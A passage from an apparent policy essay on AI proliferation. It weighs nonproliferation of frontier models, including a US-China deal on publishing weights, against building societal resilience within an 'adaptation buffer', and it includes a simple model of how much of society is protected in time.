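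Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have discovered about half of the innovations behind two leading models with fewer than eight H100s, or roughly 10²¹ operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that much computing would cost about $1,400. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them to learn whether an idea works at scale. Scher also guesses that making such research illegal would reduce the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level.

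China and the United States might find a narrower deal easier. Each would bar its labs from publishing the weights of any model that failed an agreed test of whether it could help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Because published weights are visible to anyone, each side could see most violations without inspecting the other's laboratories. The deal would not prevent theft or stop either government from using the models itself, but it would apply to most of the half-dozen labs whose releases everyone else depends on.

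### Adapting to the spread

Some researchers would focus mainly on making society more resilient to harm from AI. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and thinks using it well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to prevent the spread indefinitely. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience because it spreads protection among many institutions, whereas nonproliferation can fail after one leak. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

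Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. For cyberattacks, this could mean catching criminals before they act, patching software, and having hospitals keep backups and practise restoring them. These measures help no matter who built the attacker's model, even if it was an anonymous developer whom no regulator could find.

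Defenders can also use the models that cause concern. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions from its July break-in, and Uren quotes the company's estimate that this took hours instead of days. A ban on Chinese weights would have prevented the company from using GLM-5.2.

The difficulty is time. If organisations take *T* months on average to install some protection, and each is equally likely to finish in any month, the share protected by the end of a buffer of *L* months is roughly

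1 − e^(−*L*/*T*).

If defences take two months on average to prepare, 92 per cent are ready within a five-month lag. If they take a year on average, only 34 per cent are. So adaptation can work for browsers that update themselves, but hospitals with old equipment will mostly adapt too late, and a new vaccine will certainly arrive too late.

With a lag this short, governments have to pay for protection before a dangerous capability appears, and that protection has to work against many kinds of attack. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling masks, replacing old software and training people to restore systems. Most of this would also help against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics, which makes it better value than a measure that helps only if AI becomes very dangerous. Taxpayers and organisations that had no part in building the models would bear most of the cost.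 A levy on developers could cover some of it, but would miss foreign labs and anyone who gives models away.

Adaptation also depends on some of the milder controls. If labs had to warn officials about a dangerous capability three months before releasing a model, a five-month buffer would become eight, and the share of slow organisations protected in time would rise from 34 to 49 per cent. The warning would be useless if somebody stole the weights during those three months.
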